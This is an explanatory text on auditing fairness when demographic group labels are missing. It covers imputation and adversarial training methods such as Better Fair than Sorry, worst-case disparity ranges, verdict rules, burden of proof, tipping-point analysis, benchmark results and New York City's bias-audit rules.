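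If labels are missing for 40% of group B and 20% of group A, a missing label is evidence about a person's group. For someone whose other data make the two groups equally likely, it raises the probability of group B to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) = 67%. Jiang and colleagues apply the same rule with a neural network, which predicts the group from many characteristics at once. They then draw 100 random sets of labels from these probabilities and train the model to reduce the average disparity across them. A worst-case method would instead use the most unfavourable set, however improbable, and so lose the information about which labels are likely.

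The method needs some known labels. Its main assumption is that people in the same group are equally likely to withhold their label, whatever their other characteristics. It also starts from a prior guess about the withholding rates, partly to keep the network from swapping the two groups.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on US income data, with sex as the group, after deleting labels at known rates. The table gives the average rates it recovered.

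| True withholding rates | Recovered rates |
|---|---|
| 40% and 80% | 43% and 86% |
| 20% and 40% | 32% and 35% |
| 10% and 20% | 11% and 28% |

In the middle row, the method missed most of the difference between the groups. For the person whose other data were uninformative, the recovered rates would give a 52% probability of belonging to the second group, instead of the correct 67%. Models trained this way still usually balanced accuracy and fairness better than rival methods that also lacked full labels.

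The deletions followed the method's main assumption exactly, so the test doesn't show what happens when the assumption is false. If the assumption is true, an auditor can already measure each group's approval rate from the labelled members, and hardly needs the method to find the approval gap. The method is more useful for training a model with few labels than for deciding whether to trust an audit.

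### How "Better Fair than Sorry" works

Lina and Silva instead assume that someone may have hidden labels selectively. In their small credit network, ordinary imputation lowered the disparity from 0.25 to 0.09, while the worst case was 0.47. Selective withholding can make a biased model look fair because the developer checks it against imputed labels that hide the bias. They argue that withholding labels is a more practical threat than falsifying data, since a missing entry looks like an ordinary fault.

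In tests with less than half of the labels available, standard imputation consistently understated how closely group and outcome were related. It did only slightly better when labels were missing at random. Imputation itself therefore seems to cause part of the problem, whether or not anyone hid the labels.

The training method Better Fair than Sorry (BFtS) appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. It works on networks of people, such as defendants linked by similar criminal histories, and uses three neural networks, called players.

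The classifier predicts each person's outcome, such as whether a defendant will get bail. To do so, it turns the data about a person and their neighbours in the network into a list of numbers, h.

The bias detector tries to guess the person's group from h. If it succeeds, the classifier's decisions may depend on the group. Let f(h) be the probability that it gives to group B. Its score is

L_bias = average of log f(h) for people labelled B + average of log(1 − f(h)) for people labelled A.

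The labels here are the real ones where they exist and imputed ones elsewhere. A detector that can't distinguish the groups gives everyone a probability of 0.5 and scores −1.39. One that always gives 90% to the right group scores −0.21. The detector tries to raise this score, and the classifier tries to lower it while still predicting outcomes well:

classifier minimizes L_class + α × L_bias.

L_class measures its prediction errors, and α sets how much fairness counts.

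The imputer fills in the missing group labels. It tries to match the known labels, but it also helps the detector:

imputer minimizes L_imp − β × L_bias.

L_imp measures the imputer's errors on people whose group is known. It requires a larger margin of confidence for the smaller group, so that the imputer can't do well by assigning everyone to the larger one. If one group has 16 times as many labelled members as the other, the larger group's margin is half the smaller group's.

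The weight β controls the trade-off between imputation accuracy and pessimism. Suppose one way of filling the gaps has an L_imp of 0.30 and an L_bias of −1.2, while a less accurate way has 0.50 and −0.6. The second scores better overall if β is greater than one third. With β at zero, the imputer would be an ordinary one, optimized only for accuracy.

Training repeatedly updates the imputer, the detector and the classifier, in that order. Jiang and colleagues prevent the fairness penalty from changing the guesses about people's groups, because a model shouldn't look fairer by reassigning someone's gender. BFtS lets fairness influence the guesses, but pushes them in the direction that makes the model look less fair.

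### What the minimax theorems prove

Lina and Silva prove that the ideal imputer finds the labels that give the largest disparity in positive decisions, and that the ideal classifier minimizes this disparity. Since the smallest possible value is zero, they conclude that the ideal classifier has no disparity even under the worst imputation.

The proof begins with the best possible detector, which gives group B the probability

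f(h) = p(h | B) ÷ [p(h | B) + p(h | A)].

Substituting this into the score gives

L_bias = −log 4 + 2 × JS.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two groups' distributions of h. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, if they don't overlap. The imputer therefore assigns labels that maximize this divergence, while the classifier is trained to reduce it.

The last step, from this divergence to the disparity in decisions, is weak because a larger divergence can come with a smaller disparity. Suppose a classifier approves 40 of 100 people. Under one set of labels, it approves 40 of 80 people in group A and none of 20 in group B. The disparity is 50 points, and the divergence between the groups' decisions is 0.22. Under another set, it approves 30 of 40 in group A and 10 of 60 in group B. The disparity rises to 58 points, but the divergence falls to 0.18.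 An imputer that picked the set with the larger divergence would therefore pick the one with the smaller disparity.

This problem disappears if the imputer can choose any labels, because it can then maximize both measures by putting everyone the classifier approves in one group and everyone it rejects in the other. But with that much freedom, the only classifiers with no worst-case disparity are those that approve everybody or nobody. In practice, known labels and the accuracy term L_imp limit the imputer. The theorems leave out L_imp and the classifier's prediction errors, so they don't exactly describe the game that the software solves.

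The theorems also assume that all three players are optimal. Real networks improve in small steps and may stop at a worse solution. The guarantee covers only imputations that the imputer network can produce. If the true labels follow a pattern that the imputer can't represent, the real disparity could be larger than the one the classifier trained against.

### How well it works without any labels

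BFtS can run even when the developer has no group labels. The imputer then learns from the recorded outcomes, assuming that the disadvantaged group tends to have worse ones, and assigns people with predicted bad outcomes to that group. This is a crude guess, and it would get the groups backwards if the group of concern had better recorded outcomes.

The only comparable method in the study was RNF (2021), which also guesses the groups. The table gives the disparity in positive predictions in percentage points, measured with the true labels.

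| Data (group) | Ordinary training | RNF, no labels | BFtS, no labels | BFtS, 30% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail (race) | 19.1 | 11.7 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| Credit card clients (age) | 12.1 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| German bank clients (gender) | 8.3 | 9.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| Basketball players (nationality) | 13.1 | 6.5 | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Slovak social network, first sample (region) | 12.1 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
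| Slovak social network, second sample (region) | 11.1 | 7.6 | 4.3 | 1.9 |

BFtS had a smaller disparity than RNF on all six datasets and usually predicted about as well or slightly better. On the bail data, BFtS with no labels did almost as well as FairGNN, which uses ordinary imputation, did with 30% of the labels (7.9 points). But a 30% sample of labels cut BFtS's disparity by more than half on three datasets, even though the labels were missing in a pattern meant to mislead imputation.

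With 30% of labels, BFtS also had the smallest disparity on every dataset except the credit card data, where two rivals did slightly better. But pessimism may not explain most of this advantage. Lina and Silva repeated the test on four of the real datasets with a standard loss for the imputer, which gives the smaller group no extra margin. The disparity rose on all four, from 2.7 to 4.1 points for the German bank clients and from 1.1 to 2.1 for the basketball players. Without the extra margin, BFtS beat every rival only on the bail data.

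BFtS's imputed labels were more accurate than FairGNN's on five of the six datasets and equally accurate on the other. On the bail data, 63% of BFtS's labels were correct, compared with 56% of FairGNN's. BFtS's labels are fairly careful guesses with a pessimistic slant, far from the most extreme labels possible. The slant has some effect, since a higher β reduced the disparity on the bail data but also lowered accuracy somewhat.

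Lina and Silva acknowledge that BFtS may overestimate the bias in the complete data, as it did on the bail data. A developer may accept this in training, where it makes the model somewhat less accurate, but it is a bigger problem in an audit. The disparity under BFtS's labels is too pessimistic to be a fair estimate, and it isn't an upper limit either, because the imputer is also trained to be accurate. Lina and Silva set β by how well the model predicted outcomes, which is not evidence of how the labels went missing. To find a worst case, an auditor has to state which label assignments are plausible and calculate the range of disparities directly.

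### What evidence would settle it for one audit

The easiest check is to compare how often approved and rejected people have labels, but this can't show whether labels are missing by accident or by design. Among the 100 applicants, 82% of those approved and 77% of those rejected had labels. These rates are similar, yet the disparity could be anywhere from −16 to 24 points, because opposite patterns of missing labels in the two groups can cancel out.

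To correct the estimate with the odds formula, an auditor needs the label rate for each of the four combinations of group and decision. For the lender whose disparity seemed to be 12.2 points, dividing group B's estimated odds of approval by 0.75 (0.6 ÷ 0.8) gives the group's true approval rate of 55% and the true disparity of 5 points.

The strongest evidence would come from linking people's records to another source, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Few auditors can use confidential census data, but some could use voter files that record race, as the study of US tax audits did. Labels disagreed for 8.0% of patients, so the second source won't always agree with the first, especially for small groups.

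Following up a random sample of the people without labels is more practical. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* describes how a registry of children with arthritis completed its records. Without this work, comparisons between groups would have left out almost a third of the patients. For the lender, a follow-up would show that it had approved 71% of group B's unlabelled members but 48% of the labelled ones. If the groups were the same size, about 100 replies would probably be enough to reveal a difference that large.

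Testing an imputation program on people with known labels is much weaker evidence. *Handling Missing Race and Ethnicity in an EHR-Based Study* ran such a test on records of children treated at two Atlanta hospitals. The best methods predicted race correctly for 84% of the test cases and ethnicity for 91%, but did worst for Hispanic children and those in the "Other" race category. This kind of test can expose a bad program, but it can't show whether a program that does well on it would work equally well for people who withheld their labels, because none of them are in the test.

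When an organization asked for the labels also matters. If it asked before making its decisions, the decisions can't have influenced who answered, although something related to the decisions, such as age, could still have done so. For labels collected afterwards, He, Baranowska and colleagues recommend user studies of why people do or don't share their data. Tomar wants every audit to report whether the loss of labels depends on the group and whose labels are lost.

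Whether an auditor should suspect deliberate withholding depends mainly on who controls the records. If an independent body collected the labels and logged every deletion, the auditor can largely rule out deliberate withholding and concentrate on people's own reasons for not answering. If the audited company chose which labels to hand over, the auditor has no good reason to exclude even extreme assignments of the missing labels until the company provides them or lets someone else check them.

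## When a range should change the verdict

Two auditors can agree that the disparity among the 100 applicants could be anywhere from −16 to 24 points and still disagree about the verdict. One may clear the model because nobody has proved a violation, while the other may refuse to clear it because a violation is still possible.

### Pass, fail or undetermined

The verdict rules used so far can be written with L for the lowest possible disparity, U for the highest and τ for the tolerance:

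pass if L ≥ −τ and U ≤ τ

fail if L > τ or U < −τ

undetermined otherwise.

Applied to three ranges from earlier examples, with a tolerance of 10 points, they give one verdict of each kind.

| Audit | Disparity range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 100 applicants, 59 of them known to be in group B | 4.3 to 8.4 | Pass |
| Two neighbourhoods, with labels for everyone in Southside | 19.0 to 31.0 | Fail |
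| 100 applicants, nothing else known | −16.0 to 24.0 | Undetermined |

The last range is inconclusive. Both ends are outside the tolerance, but the values in the middle are within it, and one of them could be the true disparity.

If the range contains the true disparity, these rules never produce a wrong pass or fail. To allow for sampling error, the auditor widens the range by the margin of error before applying the rules. For example, with a tolerance of 15 points, the second lender fails. If the labelled applicants were a sample and the margin were 5 points at each end, the range would become 14 to 36 points and the verdict would be undetermined.

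The auditor should set the tolerance before calculating the range, because anyone who chose it afterwards could pick the verdict. For example, the estimated racial gap in US tax audit rates was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points. That is a fail with a tolerance of 0.5 points, undetermined with 1 point and a pass with 2 points.

### Who gains from missing labels

When missing labels leave the verdict undetermined, the side without the burden of proof benefits. The company can keep using its model if the regulator has to prove a violation, but not if the company has to prove that the model is fair.

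Suppose a lender approves 300 of 500 applicants in group A (60%) and 240 of 500 in group B (48%). The disparity is 12 points, so the model fails an audit with a tolerance of 10. The lender then deletes the group labels of six approved members of A and six rejected members of B. The auditor now has to allow for the possibility that the six approved applicants belong to B and the six rejected ones to A, which would make the approval rates 58.8% and 49.2%. The disparity could be anywhere from 9.6 to 12 points, so the verdict is undetermined. If the regulator has the burden of proof, the lender has avoided failing by deleting 1.2% of its labels.

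Giving the lender the burden of proof removes this incentive, but it can punish lenders that did nothing wrong. In the earlier example with equal groups and a disparity of 5 points, the verdict became undetermined once 10% of applicants declined to state their group, so the lender would fail because of its applicants' choices.

US federal hiring guidelines take a middle course, counting missing records against an employer only when other evidence also suggests an adverse impact. Employers should keep records that show the impact of their selection procedures, according to *Information on impact*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). If an employer has not kept them, enforcement agencies may infer that a procedure had an adverse impact on a group, but only if the employer also has fewer members of that group in the job than the relevant labour market would suggest (Code of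 Federal Regulations, 2010). The proposed rescission of the guidelines would end this rule.

It seems reasonable to put the burden of proof on whoever could have prevented the labels from going missing. A company that deleted labels, or never asked for them when the law allowed it, would have to show that the whole range is within the tolerance. A company would not have to show this if its applicants ignored a questionnaire from an independent body. Without this rule, even an honest company would have little reason to pay for labels that a regulator could use only against it.

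### Certifying a violation or screening for one

The right standard of evidence also depends on what the auditor will do with the verdict. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying violations from screening for them. Certification is a formal finding that a disparity exceeds the tolerance, so the main concern is to avoid false findings. Screening is an early warning, so missing a real violation may be worse than raising a false alarm.

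The certification test calculates a lower confidence bound that, in large samples, exceeds the true disparity at most 5% of the time. The auditor certifies a violation only if this bound exceeds the tolerance. If the bound is above zero but within the tolerance, the data provide evidence of a disparity but don't show that it is unacceptable.

A false finding is most likely when the true disparity exactly equals the tolerance, so Tang and colleagues set the certification test's 5% error rate at that point. Their screening test catches more violations but produces more false alarms at that point. The table shows how often each test would flag a model, calculated from their large-sample formulas and simulation settings.

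| True disparity | Certification | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| Well within the tolerance | About 0% | 5% |
| Equal to the tolerance | 5% | 13% |
| One standard error above it | 26% | 38% |
| Two standard errors above it | 64% | 74% |

The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error. Both tests assume that the auditor knows everyone's group, so they account for sampling error but not for missing labels.

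When group labels are missing, an auditor can apply the same distinction to the two ends of the disparity range. The auditor can certify a violation against group B if the smallest possible disparity exceeds the tolerance, and can screen for one by checking whether the largest does. For the 100 applicants, only the largest possible disparity exceeds the tolerance, so the auditor would raise an alert but not report a violation.

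Screening this way works only if the ranges are fairly narrow. With the widest bounds from Gerchick and colleagues, it would flag 70% of the ratios in New York City's hiring audits, which is too many to be useful. Their milder assumption about unlabelled applicants reduced the figure to 28%. That assumption is too weak a basis for clearing an employer, but it could help a regulator decide which employers to examine first.

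### Reporting the midpoint

Sometimes an auditor has to report a single number, for example because a form has only one box for the disparity. If the auditor reports m, the true disparity could differ from it by as much as m − L or U − m, whichever is larger. The larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal, which happens at the midpoint:

m = (L + U) ÷ 2.

The largest possible error is then half the width of the range. This makes the midpoint the minimax estimate.

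For the 100 applicants, the midpoint is 4 points and could be wrong by up to 20. For Northside and Southside, the midpoint is 14.3 points and could be wrong by up to 59.5. The weighted estimate of 11.9 points could be wrong by up to 61.9, only slightly more than the midpoint. The regression estimate of 40 points could be wrong by up to 85.2.

The midpoint of the range may not be the most likely disparity, because it depends only on the two ends, which are often the least plausible values. For example, knowing that the model rejected at least a third of group A's unlabelled members lowered the top of the range from 24 to 12.9 points but left the bottom at −16. The midpoint would move from 4 to −1.5 points, suggesting that group A does slightly worse, even though it did better among the labelled applicants.

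An auditor who must pass or fail every model can also use the midpoint to decide. Suppose that only disparities against group B matter, and that the harm from a wrong verdict grows with the distance between the true disparity and the tolerance. If the range includes values on both sides of the tolerance, that distance is at most U − τ for a wrong pass and τ − L for a wrong fail. To minimize the worst-case harm, the auditor passes the model when U − τ is no larger than τ − L, that is, when the midpoint is no higher than the tolerance.

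If a wrong pass is k times as harmful per point as a wrong fail, the auditor passes the model when

(kU + L) ÷ (k + 1) ≤ τ.

For the 100 applicants, the left side is 4 when k is 1, so the model passes, and 10.7 when k is 2, so it fails. A regulator who considers a wrong pass twice as harmful would therefore reach the opposite verdict from the same data.

### How many labels would change the verdict

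A tipping-point analysis starts from a plausible assignment of the missing labels and measures how far that assignment would have to change to alter the verdict. For the 100 applicants, a natural starting assignment splits the ten unlabelled approvals and the ten unlabelled rejections evenly between the two groups, which gives approval rates of 58% and 54%, a disparity of 4 percentage points.

Swapping the group labels of an approved person in B and a rejected person in A raises group A's approval rate by 2 points and lowers group B's by 2, so the disparity rises by 4. One swap brings the disparity to 8 points, which is still acceptable, but a second brings it to 12, so changing four people's labels makes the model fail.

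With groups of fixed size, the number of swaps needed is the smallest whole number k for which

d + k × (1/n_A + 1/n_B) > τ,

where d is the starting disparity and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. If the sizes can change, three people are enough. Moving three rejected people from A to B gives rates of 29 of 47 and 27 of 53, a disparity of 10.8 points.

The two swaps involve only four people out of 100, but the auditor should also consider the approval rates they imply. The model would have approved 70% of group A's unlabelled members and 30% of group B's, a gap of 40 points. Among labelled applicants, the rates were 60% and 55%, a gap of 5 points. To conclude that the model fails, the auditor must believe that the gap is that much larger among people without labels. For the model to fail in the other direction, with group A doing worse, would take four swaps and even stranger approval rates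 of 10% for group A and 90% for group B.

In such a small audit, chance could produce a gap of this size. There are 1,048,576 ways to assign the 20 people to the two groups, and about 9.5% of them put the disparity outside the tolerance. In an audit ten times as large with the same proportions, the verdict would change after 16 swaps, at which point the model would have approved 66% of group A's unlabelled members and 34% of group B's. With 100 unlabelled people in each group, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance, so it would need a systematic cause.

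The analysis narrows the disagreement over the verdict without settling it. People who disagree can look for evidence on whether a 40-point gap among the unlabelled applicants is believable.

### How much error makes a result uninformative

Missing labels are only one reason an audit's data may be wrong. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) examines three others. The recorded outcome may be a poor substitute for the real one, as when performance reviews stand in for the quality of an employee's work. The data may leave out part of the population. A company's other policies may also affect the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default.

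The auditor can do a sensitivity analysis by assuming a value for the size of the problem, such as the share of outcomes that are wrong, and calculating the range of possible disparities. The auditor then increases that value and recalculates until the range is too wide to be informative.

Small errors in the data were often enough to change the verdict. In one test, Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on US income data to satisfy equalized odds. When they allowed for up to 5% of outcomes being wrong and up to 5% of the population being absent, the worst-case disparity reached the measure's maximum. All 14 benchmark datasets they examined had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all three. Across these datasets, demographic parity was less sensitive to error than measures that depend on the true outcome.

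A verdict can change long before a result becomes uninformative. For the 100 applicants, two swaps are enough to change the verdict, but the full range extends three swaps further in the same direction. The tipping point is therefore more useful to an auditor who has a tolerance, while the approach of Fawkes and colleagues suits one who wants to know whether the data are good enough to measure fairness at all.

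Both kinds of analysis depend on their assumptions. Fawkes and colleagues reproduced an earlier study of COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending, in which the range came from crimes police might have missed. Adding one assumption about the cause of the recording errors reduced the range for the false-negative rate to a single value. They recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others one at a time, so the auditor can see which ones change the result. They didn't model errors in group labels, and refer readers to Kallus and colleagues for that.

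### Comparing missing labels with an ordinary rerun

The strongest evidence that missing labels matter less than one might fear comes from Tomar's benchmark. Hiding the labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while an ordinary rerun changed it in 53.8%. If audits are that unstable anyway, an auditor might reasonably worry about the instability before the missing labels.

Each simulated audit compared five ways to build a model from US census data: ordinary training and four methods that might make the model fairer. It then recommended one of the five by a fixed criterion. Four prediction tasks, 28 ways to split the data by year or state, and five random seeds gave 560 sets of audits. Tomar applied four criteria to each set, hid labels in ten ways, and compared each resulting recommendation with the one under full labels, which made 22,400 comparisons. The baseline came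 from pairs of audits with full labels but different seeds.

The recommendation changed more often when fewer labels were available, from 20.1% of comparisons with 80% of labels to 60.2% with none. The last figure is above the 53.8% baseline, so an audit without labels seems less stable than an ordinary rerun.

Most of that excess is an artefact. Two of the fairness methods need group labels, and without any they produce the same model as ordinary training. The audit broke such ties alphabetically, and Tomar first counted a switch from one of these methods to ordinary training as a change, even though the models were identical. Counting identical models as one reduced the figure from 60.2% to 43.7%.

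The overall averages hide a large difference between the criteria, however. The table shows how often the recommendation changed.

| Criterion for the recommendation | Rerun with all labels | No labels, identical models counted once |
|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds, with a limit on lost accuracy | 66.7% | 29.8% |
| Accuracy for the worst-off group | 66.1% | 30.5% |
| Equalized odds across combinations of race and sex | 49.0% | 50.2% |
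| Demographic parity | 33.6% | 64.3% |
| All four | 53.8% | 43.7% |

When the audit recommended the method with the smallest gap in approval rates (demographic parity), removing every label changed the recommendation almost twice as often as rerunning the audit did. Keeping a random 10% of labels lowered the rate of changed recommendations to 37.0%, slightly above the rate from rerunning, and keeping 20% lowered it to 31.8%, which removed most of the problem.

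The baseline may also be too high for a fair comparison, because each rerun drew a different sample of people. A rerun with the same people would probably change fewer recommendations, and some of the results with partial labels might then exceed this lower baseline.

A more important limit is that Tomar always used the true labels to measure disparities. An auditor who had those labels for the 100 applicants would see a single disparity rather than a range. The benchmark therefore tests the choice of method, not whether a verdict is safe. To test verdicts, a study would have to hide the labels from the auditor as well, and count how often the auditor's verdict differed from the one based on full labels.

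The benchmark gives auditors a good reason to measure how much results vary between reruns. Many of the changes in recommendation were between methods with very similar scores. When Tomar counted only cases in which each audit's recommended method led by at least 1 percentage point, the share of changed recommendations fell from 37.3% to 18.1%. An auditor who reports the effect of missing labels but not the variation between reruns may blame the missing labels for a change that would have happened anyway.

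### What New York City requires

For audits under New York City's bias-audit law, Local Law 144, the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York requires selection rates and impact ratios (each category's rate divided by the highest) by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit must also state how many people the tool assessed but the calculations left out because their category was unknown.

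The city added this duty after public comments on a draft, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Employers must publish the number in their summary of results, but they don't have to publish a range for the ratios or how many of these people the tool selected.

The rules include a sample audit in which the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), and assessed another 250 people whose sex or race was unknown. Suppose none of those 250 had a recorded sex, but all were men or women. However many of them the tool selected, the men's rate minus the women's would be between −8.4 and 9.8 points, and the ratio between the rates would be at least 0.8. The tool would therefore pass with a tolerance of 10 points and also meet the four-fifths threshold.

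The comparison by race is much more fragile. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants (52%), giving a ratio of 0.84. If 22 of the 250 unknown people were Black and the tool rejected all 22, the ratio would fall below 0.8, provided that the others left the white rate unchanged. A reader has to do the calculation to see that the published count of 250 unknowns could change the result of this comparison but not the other.

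Auditors may leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but they must explain why and still publish its selection rate and number of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found that this exception often removed the ratios for Native Hawaiian, Pacific Islander and Native American applicants. A few missing labels could also change the rates for these groups the most.

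The law requires an audit, but employers don't have to take any particular action in response to the results, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Other laws against discrimination still apply. In 53% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, at least one published ratio was below 0.8 even with the unlabelled people left out. When they published their study in 2025, they knew of no enforcement action under the law.

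Auditors seem free to publish a range. The department's guidance describes its requirements as a minimum and lets auditors add explanations of the data or calculations. The ban on imputed labels doesn't rule out a range, because an auditor can calculate one without guessing anyone's group. The guidance doesn't mention ranges, so an auditor would be wise to publish one alongside the required figures and not in place of them.

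### What an audit report should disclose

A reader should be able to recalculate the range and see what the verdict depends on. For the 100 applicants, the calculation takes only a few lines.

| Item | What the auditor reports |
|---|---|
| Tolerance, set in advance | 10 points |
| Labelled applicants | 24 of 40 approved in group A, 22 of 40 in group B |
| Unlabelled applicants | 10 of 20 approved |
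| Range with no further assumptions | −16 to 24 points |
| Range if each group has 4 to 6 of the unlabelled approvals and 4 to 6 of the unlabelled rejections | 0 to 8 points |
| Tipping point, with 10 unlabelled people in each group | Approval rates of 70% in group A and 30% in group B among unlabelled people |
| Verdict | Undetermined, or pass under the stated assumption |

The report should also explain who collected the labels, why some are missing and who has the burden of proof. Readers need this information to judge whether the assumption behind the pass is reasonable.

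Tomar proposes nine disclosures for audits that compare several methods. They include every method considered, the rule for choosing among them, any methods that gave identical predictions, and how often the recommendation changes in a rerun with full labels. None requires a company to collect new demographic data.

Three of the nine concern whom a fairness method harms: the gaps between combinations of race and sex, the accuracy for the worst-off group, and which group that is. A smaller gap alone does not show that a method is an improvement. One method in the benchmark, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group, reduced the equalized-odds gap across combinations of race and sex by 8.7 points on average, but it also reduced accuracy by 13.3 points, both for the whole population and for the worst-off combination.
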